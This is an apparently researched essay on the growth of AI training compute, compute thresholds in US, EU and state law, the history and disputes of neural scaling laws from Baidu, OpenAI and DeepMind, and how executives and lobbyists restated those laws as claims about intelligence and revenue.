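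| Epoch AI | Ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 5.2 months |

The period OpenAI studied explains much of the gap. A fit to 31 models from those five years gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, while a fit to 93 models from 2012 to early 2022 gives 5.7 months. OpenAI's figure was therefore about right for its period, but growth was unusually fast then. Epoch tentatively suggests that researchers could scale up quickly at first because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the compute already available, but that beyond about 10^22 operations they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

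AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master explain another part of the difference between OpenAI's growth estimate and Epoch's. DeepMind trained both with far more compute than any other model at the time, and used most of it to simulate games. They make the trend in OpenAI's series steeper because they come at its end. In a series that begins in 2018, they come near the start and make later growth look slow, so leaving them out raises Epoch's recent estimate from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold.

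Over five years, OpenAI's rate of 11.5-fold growth a year multiplies compute by about 200,000, while 4.5-fold growth a year multiplies it by about 1,850. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Starting from GPT-3, fourfold yearly growth would give a largest model of about 1 × 10^25 operations by that date, and fivefold growth would give 3 × 10^25. OpenAI's rate would give 2.8 × 10^26, which is 14 times Epoch AI's estimate.

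That test favors Epoch, because Epoch fitted its growth rate to data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch got estimates from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold growth. The resulting forecast for GPT-4 is about 0.8 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25, a wide range that includes the right answer.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Among the five largest models at any time, compute has grown about 10,000-fold over those years. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more computing each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold yearly growth, most of it from higher spending. Epoch AI expects the trends to continue through 2030.

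Other figures suggest limits to the growth of training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so if the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of new chips doubles annually. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and an Epoch AI analysis projects that run length will reach a practical maximum of about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that leading companies can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but not indefinitely. It also puts yearly capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion. That was the world's total hardware budget in 2018, when OpenAI cited it as the reason the limits were far away.

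A slower trend also delays when the cost becomes absurd. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* calculated that the most expensive run would pass 1 percent of US GDP around 2032 at the measured rate. On the CSET paper's trendline, that would have happened in mid-2024.

### Compute in law

OpenAI chose compute per model as "the number most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". Lawmakers adopted compute for much the same reason. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law treats a model differently, and the main question is whether exceeding it prompts an examination of the model or is enough to decide how the law treats it.

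President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its size, its general usefulness and what it could do, such as help non-experts make biological weapons. The definition included no amount of compute, but companies needed to know when to report, so the order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of models trained with more than that had to give the government their safety test results and describe how they protected the models. The Commerce secretary was to replace the threshold with better technical conditions and update them regularly.

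The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A specialised model can be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute, so the drafters evidently did not think one threshold suited every kind of AI.

Another provision covered foreign customers who rented American computing power. Until the secretary decided otherwise, a model was to "be considered to have potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a large cluster. The provision stated no way for a developer to show that its model lacked these capabilities. It treated compute as sufficient evidence of them, whereas the reporting rule used compute to decide which developers had to answer questions.

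President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), before any publicly known model had crossed the main threshold. The first to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and has more ways to correct it. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities. The law classes it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The provider can argue under Article 52 that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it can amend the threshold to reflect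 the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve.

The Commission has been slow to use that last power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold. In July the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), a regulation to simplify how the Act takes effect. The Act had set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

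California kept the training compute threshold from Biden's executive order after the order was revoked. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill with the same threshold in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In September 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must report serious safety incidents, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks.

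The California law makes compute part of its definition instead of treating it as evidence of something else, so a developer cannot rebut it. The legislature stated in its findings that models behind the frontier might become dangerous and require further laws. It also told a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year starting in 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

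The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed had a more complex test. It combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, and it also covered cheaper models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's, and the amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

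Fixed legal thresholds are poorly suited to training compute that keeps growing, because more models exceed them each year. At fivefold yearly growth, training compute crosses the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in about 17 months. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its range for 2030 was 61 to 528, depending mainly on investment. These counts treat a model and its later variants as one, so a regulator who counted each variant would find more.

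### A first filter or a poor proxy

The best-known defence of thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. But it correlates with ability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They argued that no other proposed measure had all these advantages. They concluded that regulators should use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and should base safety measures on the examination. They also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time.

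Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and distillation let small models match older large ones. A model can also gain ability from extra computing while it answers a question, which a count of training operations does not include. She wanted thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other indicators of risk.

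Some evidence favours Hooker. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. But when a compute threshold is used as a first filter, flagging a large model that turns out to be ordinary does little harm, because it leads only to an unnecessary examination. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, and Heim and Koessler's defence is weaker there. Distillation makes such models more likely, which is why New York's original bill addressed it and why the Commission's power to designate smaller models matters.

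Both sides want thresholds that change, so they are closer on policy than their conclusions suggest. The European and Californian laws allow updates, but neither adjusts its threshold automatically. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether regulators will update the thresholds quickly enough.

The US government has since tried an approach without a compute threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which agencies use classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer the model for up to 30 days of government review before they give it to other partners. Such tests measure ability directly, which answers much of Hooker's criticism. However, they can't be run until a model exists, whereas a developer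 knows its compute budget before training begins. The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers can decline to take part because the review is voluntary.

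## Neural scaling laws: what the papers measured

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Less than two years after OpenAI's 2018 post on compute, its researchers published formulas relating a model's loss to its size, training data and training compute. These neural scaling laws have predicted loss well, but they do not predict what a model with a lower loss will be able to do.

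### Loss and power laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 5 percent gives a loss of 3. Researchers average the loss over text that the model did not see in training. Even a perfect model could not always predict the next token, so the average cannot fall to zero. The part that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss.

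A power law has the form

y = a × x^(−b)

where a and b are constants. Multiplying x by ten always divides y by the same number, 10^b. The line is straight if both axes of the chart are logarithmic. A small b means slow progress, because halving y requires x to grow by a factor of 2^(1/b).

### The forerunner at Baidu

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu were the first to measure such curves on a large scale. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained versions of leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of the data, each about twice as large as the one before. They looked for the best model size for each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics processor time.

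In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the amount of training data. Theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but most measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35. Speech recognition had an exponent of 0.30, so ten times the data halves the error. Word-level language models had an exponent of 0.066, so halving the loss takes about 39,000 times the data. Better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper.

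Hestness and colleagues sketched three regions of a learning curve. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. As data increases, error follows the power law and then levels off at the irreducible error. They had reached that last region only in toy problems.

On the largest data sets, errors drifted above the line. The team took this as a sign that the training settings needed adjusting, and the retuned word models ended up at or just above the line. This was sensible engineering, but it made the line partly a target, as Moore's curve had become for chip makers. A good fit is weaker evidence when researchers keep tuning the runs that miss the line.

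### OpenAI's formulas

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted separate formulas for model size, data and compute. Model size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each formula applies only when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance.

| Quantity | Formula for the loss | Effect of a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
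|---|---|---|---|
| Model size N, in parameters | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower | about 9,000-fold |
| Training data D, in tokens | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower | about 1,500-fold |
| Training compute C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower | about 1-million-fold |

With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, of what it was. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, raising the probability the model typically gives the right token from 5 to 7 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Even if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that increase will take almost nine years.

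Small changes in the exponent greatly change how much compute is needed to reduce the loss. The paper also reports a compute exponent of 0.057, from runs that all processed the same number of tokens per training step, and derives one of 0.054 from its other fits. Halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute with the first exponent and about 380,000 times with the second.

The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most of the models were Transformers, and all learned from web pages linked on Reddit. Compute varied by eight orders of magnitude, but most of that range was far below the compute used to train the largest models of the day.

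### Strong sentences and their qualifications

The paper contains confident statements and the reasons to doubt them, often many pages apart.

| Statement | Qualification in the same paper |
|---|---|
| "We observe no signs of deviation" from the trends at the upper end | Performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero |
| The formulas offer a "predictive framework" and resemble the ideal gas law | No solid theory explains them, so it is hard to know when to trust them |
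| Larger models "will continue to perform better" | Returns diminish, and researchers still have to check that lower loss improves useful language tasks |
| It is "natural to conjecture" that the formulas apply to other tasks, such as images and audio | Nobody knows which results depend on the structure of language |
| "Big models may be more important than big data" | The team may have failed to tune a setting that affects scaling |

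Kaplan and colleagues' most specific qualification was a contradiction they found in their own formulas. They advised spending extra compute mostly on bigger models and letting the data grow slowly. But slow growth in data limits how far the loss can fall, so the compute formula eventually gives a lower loss than the data formula allows, and at least one of them must fail. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and called that point "many orders of magnitude away".

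GPT-3 used about a third of that amount of compute the same year, and GPT-4 used about 23 times that amount, by Epoch AI's estimate. By then OpenAI had changed the formula. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted a power law plus a constant for the irreducible loss, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. They forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, and the forecast was very close. This is the best evidence that a scaling law can forecast loss far beyond the data it was fitted to, though OpenAI had worked to make its training methods behave predictably at every size.

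### How DeepMind changed the advice

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so at a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less data. Under OpenAI's advice, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Companies followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

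Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways, and each time found that model size and data should grow about equally. With ten times the compute, both should grow about 3.2-fold. They fitted this formula for the loss:

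L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the next term is the loss added by limited model size, and the last is the loss added by limited data.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. It scored lower than Gopher on only four subjects. The team acknowledged that they had only these two comparable runs at full scale. They also saw a slight curve in the data, which suggested that following their advice might still make the largest models too big.

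The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more data than that because they are cheaper to run over years of use.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and OpenAI's to the learning-rate schedule OpenAI used. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and it usually rises during a short warm-up and then decays. OpenAI had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs performed worse than they could have.

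In later experiments, that explanation accounted for only a small part of the discrepancy. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result and then changed its methods one at a time, in more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a, where C is training compute. OpenAI had measured 0.88, or 0.73 after adjusting for batch size (the number of tokens per training step). DeepMind had found about 0.5.

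| Cumulative change to the method | Exponent a on one data set |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and other settings for each model size, without the decay | 0.50 |

For example, the warm-up was the same length for every model, so small models had to use extra data just to complete it. As a result, the best amount of data appeared to grow slowly with compute, and larger models seemed to be the better use of additional compute.

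In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) explained most of the difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's exponents with arithmetic alone. OpenAI had left embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers a network works with, out of its counts. These are a large share of a small model and a negligible share of a big one. Pearce and Song generated artificial data from DeepMind's formula, left out the embeddings, kept to the small sizes OpenAI had tested, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's.

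Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from their parameter counts because doing so gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". This also biased their advice toward oversized models, and companies spent very large sums on such models as a result. The other main cause of the bias was untuned settings, which they had mentioned as a caveat.

### What kind of law this is

Unlike physical laws, the exponents in scaling laws depend on language, network design and training practice, including the length of the learning-rate warm-up. Even a narrow error margin can mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one of their three estimates of the exponent *a*. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues partially reconstructed the data and refitted the formula, and their constants imply a value of 0.51.

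Whether more compute can halve the loss also depends on the formula. OpenAI's 2020 formula has no floor, so a million times the compute always halves the loss. DeepMind's has a floor, E, of 1.69, so a model with a loss of 3 can never reach 1.5, however much compute is used to train it. By Pearce and Song's account, the gap above the floor shrinks with an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the gap.

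The broader pattern has held up better than the constants. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's published parameter counts differed from a standard calculation by up to 15 percent. When they refitted the data with alternative counts, the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again reports approximate power laws for ordinary language models over the budgets it covers.

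Researchers are still replacing the formulas. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to training runs with a fixed ratio of data to parameters, then tested them on runs with other ratios. DeepMind's formula explained 78 percent of the variation on average and OpenAI's 50 percent. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula that cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds on one data set, but barely improved the longest extrapolation. It is fair to call the smooth fall in loss a law, but not any particular exponent.

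### From loss to abilities

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separated two claims that people often combine. One is that loss falls as a power law of compute. Measurements could refute it, but they called it uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. The other claim is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls, and they argued that no test can refute it until somebody states which abilities will appear and when. (They also credited Kaplan and colleagues with models of hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the largest one in the study.)

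Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted this rise by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

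Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jump came from the scoring. Their main example, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe it, was also GPT arithmetic. Accuracy gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit. When they instead counted how many tokens separated the answer from the right one, the improvement was smooth. They also made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

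*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a benchmark on which models of 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1, 8 and 80 percent. If each answer had five independent parts and counted only when all five were right, those scores would require a success rate per part of about 40, 60 and 96 percent, a more gradual rise than in the scores themselves.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They warned that scoring without partial credit could hide gradual progress, and on six tasks they found that loss improved while accuracy was still near chance. But they noted that jumps also appear in classification tasks, where partial credit is not a factor, and that they could not predict from the loss curves when accuracy would rise.

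The reply weakens the claim that abilities appear suddenly. It helps forecasters less, because someone who needs a correct sum cares about the whole answer. Pessimists can also be wrong to treat a model's failure as a lasting limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the network design or the training objective. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had already written that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

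### Reinforcement learning

Developers now spend much of their compute after a model has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Researchers plot the share of tasks the model solves, which is a closer measure of ability than loss.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) fits an S-curve with a ceiling to this pass rate. Curves extrapolated from early training closely matched the final results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a rival formula in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. This formula resembles the popular claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, but the paper fits it only to pass rates on particular tasks.

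Both formulas explained more than 99 percent of the variation on average, so the data do not yet show which is better. Their predictions must eventually diverge, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent and the rival formula has no upper limit. Extrapolation to as much as twice the compute was highly reliable in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss across a far larger gap in compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning outside language models, reports few earlier studies to build on. These fits are useful for planning the next run, but they are much too new to support forecasts over several years.

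### Reasoning at run time

A model can also use more compute when it answers, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first. This has worked very well on mathematics benchmarks. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the gains shrink as the reasoning gets longer, and that models sometimes abandoned an answer that was already correct. A chain of 8,000 tokens takes 16 times as much compute as one of 500.

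The benefit of longer reasoning depends heavily on the task. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens on factual questions, but its accuracy barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 percent when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget had cut off their reasoning, but they gained nothing more at 2,048. The lack of further improvement is plausible because a model cannot deduce a fact it never learned.

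Two other studies found that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduced tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, although the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop, which forced it to continue, and accuracy declined. This result is weak evidence about models that decide for themselves how long to reason, because forcing a model past its stopping point is a harsher test. No trend for run-time reasoning is yet as well established as the power laws for loss, and a curve fitted to mathematics problems would poorly predict accuracy on factual questions.

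## Neural scaling laws in company statements, lobbying and investment

Kaplan and colleagues measured how well language models predict the next token. Over the next six years, writers and company executives restated this result as a claim about intelligence, and later about revenue, though the research had measured neither.

### Branwen's scaling hypothesis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Later that month, the independent writer Gwern Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay that he has since revised. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales well, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge if they simply train larger networks. Branwen attributed a weaker form to DeepMind, whose researchers, in his view, expected to invent the parts of an artificial brain one by one and then enlarge each.

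Branwen's argument starts from loss, which he measured in bits per character. Guessing blindly among the 256 possible values of a byte gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings the loss down to about 5 bits, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and sentences begin to make sense at about 2. People reach about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, he argued, a model has to get difficult things right, such as whether a character in a story is still alive or what happens to ice cream in a freezer.

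These last gains look tiny. In one of Branwen's examples, a model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A small fall in loss can therefore reflect a real ability. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the loss which ability will come next, and Branwen admitted this. When he asked himself what a model with up to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would learn, he answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did.

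He also mixed up his units. He wrote that GPT-3 had cut GPT-2's loss by about half, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second comes from an OpenAI formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so it fell by about 25 percent. The correction helps his case, because by the same formula 1,000 times more compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, or 28 percent, a drop as large as the one that had impressed him.

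### Altman's logarithm

Neural scaling laws describe a model's loss, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, extended them to intelligence. In *Three Observations*, a blog post of 9 February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", meaning chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the computing a model does when it answers). He added that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws that predict this are accurate over many orders of magnitude.

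In February 2025, Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He added that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws predicting this are accurate over many orders of magnitude. The laws are accurate for loss, as OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 showed. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had plotted loss against parameters, training tokens and training operations, not intelligence or money, and nobody has an equally well-tested law for inference compute. The word "arbitrary" also goes further than the research did. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own formulas would contradict each other at a large enough scale, and DeepMind's formula includes a minimum loss that no amount of compute can reduce.

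In *AI's Scale* (2026), an essay for the London Review of Books, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie singled out the word "log". A logarithm means diminishing returns. If ten times the resources always add one step of intelligence, and one step costs $100 million, the next costs $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion. Some readers took the word to mean the opposite. In *OpenAI CEO* (2025), on an online discussion list, Clark took Altman to mean that a small increase in computing power leads to a big increase in intelligence. Another member pointed out that a logarithm works the other way. Clark then posted what he called the actual quote, but it was still a paraphrase and left out "roughly" and "it appears".

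Altman's answer to diminishing returns is the third of his observations, that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. The argument depends on how fast value grows. Suppose that intelligence I is the natural logarithm of resources R, and that value V grows exponentially with intelligence:

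V = e^(c × I) = R^c

If c is 1, doubling the resources doubles the value, and if c is below 1, each extra dollar brings in less than the last. Super-exponential growth would eventually exceed growth at any fixed c. Altman gave no measurement to support super-exponential growth, the claim in his post that an investor most needs to be true.

The remaining observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which Altman called "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law "at 2x every 18 months". The 18-month figure came from House at Intel, who was describing processor performance. Altman's comparison still holds after this correction, since a cost that falls tenfold a year halves every 3.6 months.

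Sam Altman wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list price for a million input tokens was $30 for GPT-4 at launch and $2.50 for GPT-4o in August 2024, a 12-fold fall. Only the much smaller GPT-4o mini, at 15 cents, was more than 150 times cheaper, so Altman may have meant that model.

### The missing unit

Altman's sentence makes sense only if intelligence has a unit. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability*, an online essay published in August, that AI has no such unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a rise from 10 to 20 percent on a benchmark can reflect a large or small gain in ability. Loss measures exactly how well a model predicts text, but Lewis argued that predicting text twice as well does not make a model twice as capable, just as reacting twice as fast does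 not make a person twice as clever.

The table uses OpenAI's 2020 compute formula to illustrate the problem. It starts from a loss of 3 and multiplies training compute by ten in each row.

| Training compute | Loss | Fall in loss | Fall in percent | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | | | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 11% | 6.9% (up 1.9 points) |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 | 11% | 9.2% (up 2.3 points) |
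| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 11% | 12.0% (up 2.7 points) |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a smaller amount than the one before, but by the same percentage, so the percentage fall matches Altman's logarithm exactly. The probability of the right token rises by more with each tenfold increase. All these measures rank the models in the same order, and on all of them an extra dollar buys less than the previous one, so MacKenzie's point about diminishing returns holds. But whether each tenfold increase brings an equal gain depends on which measure one treats as intelligence.

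Lewis found the same weakness in measures that combine many tests. Epoch AI's capabilities index puts models on a single scale using a statistical method that also underlies modern IQ tests. The distances between models on that scale depend on the shape of a curve that the method assumes. GPT-5's score rose from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. Ratings like those in chess do have a real unit, the odds of winning, but a model that beats another in 99.9 percent of coding contests is not a thousand times better at programming.

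Lewis accepted that all this usually leaves rankings unchanged, so a model that scores higher on a good test is probably better. That is enough for a customer choosing between two models, but an investor deciding whether to pay ten times as much for the next model has to know how much better it will be.

Completed work could substitute for the missing unit. Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, published a scorecard in July 2026 that measures AI by the work it accomplishes instead of by users or price per token. Companies can count finished tasks and attach a price to them, but the count depends on which tasks people choose to hand over, and it is available only after a model is in use.

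### From a blog post to a government submission

On 13 March 2025, about a month after Altman's post, OpenAI sent the White House's science office its proposals for the government's AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, signed them. The first of their three "scaling principles" is Altman's sentence about the logarithm.

Lehane kept "roughly" but dropped "it appears". He called the scaling laws "incredibly precise" instead of accurate, and added the conclusion that "investing more in AI will continue to make it better and more capable". "Precise" is a strong word for formulas whose exponents vary with the training method, even within OpenAI's first paper on them.

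The submission introduced the claim about super-exponential value with "We believe", which Altman had not done. It also described Moore's law as a doubling of transistors "roughly every two years", whereas Altman had given the wrong figure.

Lehane replaced Altman's third observation with another, that the time computers typically take to beat people on a new benchmark has fallen from 20 years to five and then to one or two. Faster progress would produce this pattern, but so would a change in the benchmarks. Lewis noted that people now design them to separate current models from the next ones. Because today's best model may nearly pass such a test when it is released, computers will beat it in less than 20 years.

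OpenAI asked the government to shield companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership from state laws on frontier models. It also wanted an end to limits on chip exports to allied countries, continued freedom to train on copyrighted material, support for data centres and energy, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. Only the request for infrastructure depends heavily on the scaling principles. Lehane justified most of the others by citing competition with China, and those arguments don't depend on whether the logarithm is right.

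### Nvidia's three laws

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2025 that two more scaling laws had emerged, according to RCR Wireless' *The three AI scaling laws and what they mean for AI infrastructure*. Nvidia's Kari Briski described all three in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*. She compared the original law, for pretraining, to empirical laws of nature such as "what goes up must come down". She wrote that more data, parameters and compute bring predictable improvements in "model intelligence and accuracy". The research papers instead described predictable improvements in loss.

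The post-training law is the claim that a trained model can improve further through techniques such as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation and pruning. It has no formula, and distillation and pruning are meant to make models smaller. Briski estimates that developing all the models derived from one original could take about 30 times the compute of pretraining it. This is a forecast of compute demand from hundreds or thousands of other developers, and it does not predict how good their models will be.

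The third law, test-time scaling, covers longer reasoning at run time, which Briski wrote can take more than 100 times the compute of a single quick answer. Researchers have measured gains from longer reasoning, but these depend heavily on the task, and on some tasks more reasoning made the answers worse.

Briski wrote that the pretraining scaling law created a need for powerful accelerated computing and that the other two laws would increase demand. After a supercomputing conference in November 2025, her colleague Harris wrote in *3 Ways NVIDIA Is Powering the Industrial Revolution* that Moore's law "has run its course" and that Nvidia's chips were uniquely placed to deliver on the three scaling laws. Harris's argument resembles Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, in which a new curve takes over when the old one flattens, except that Nvidia sells the hardware needed to follow the new curves.

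### Revenue follows compute

In January 2026, OpenAI extended the claim from intelligence to revenue. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that the company's ability to serve customers, "as measured by revenue", directly tracks available compute, and she gave three years of figures.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
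|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | more than $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

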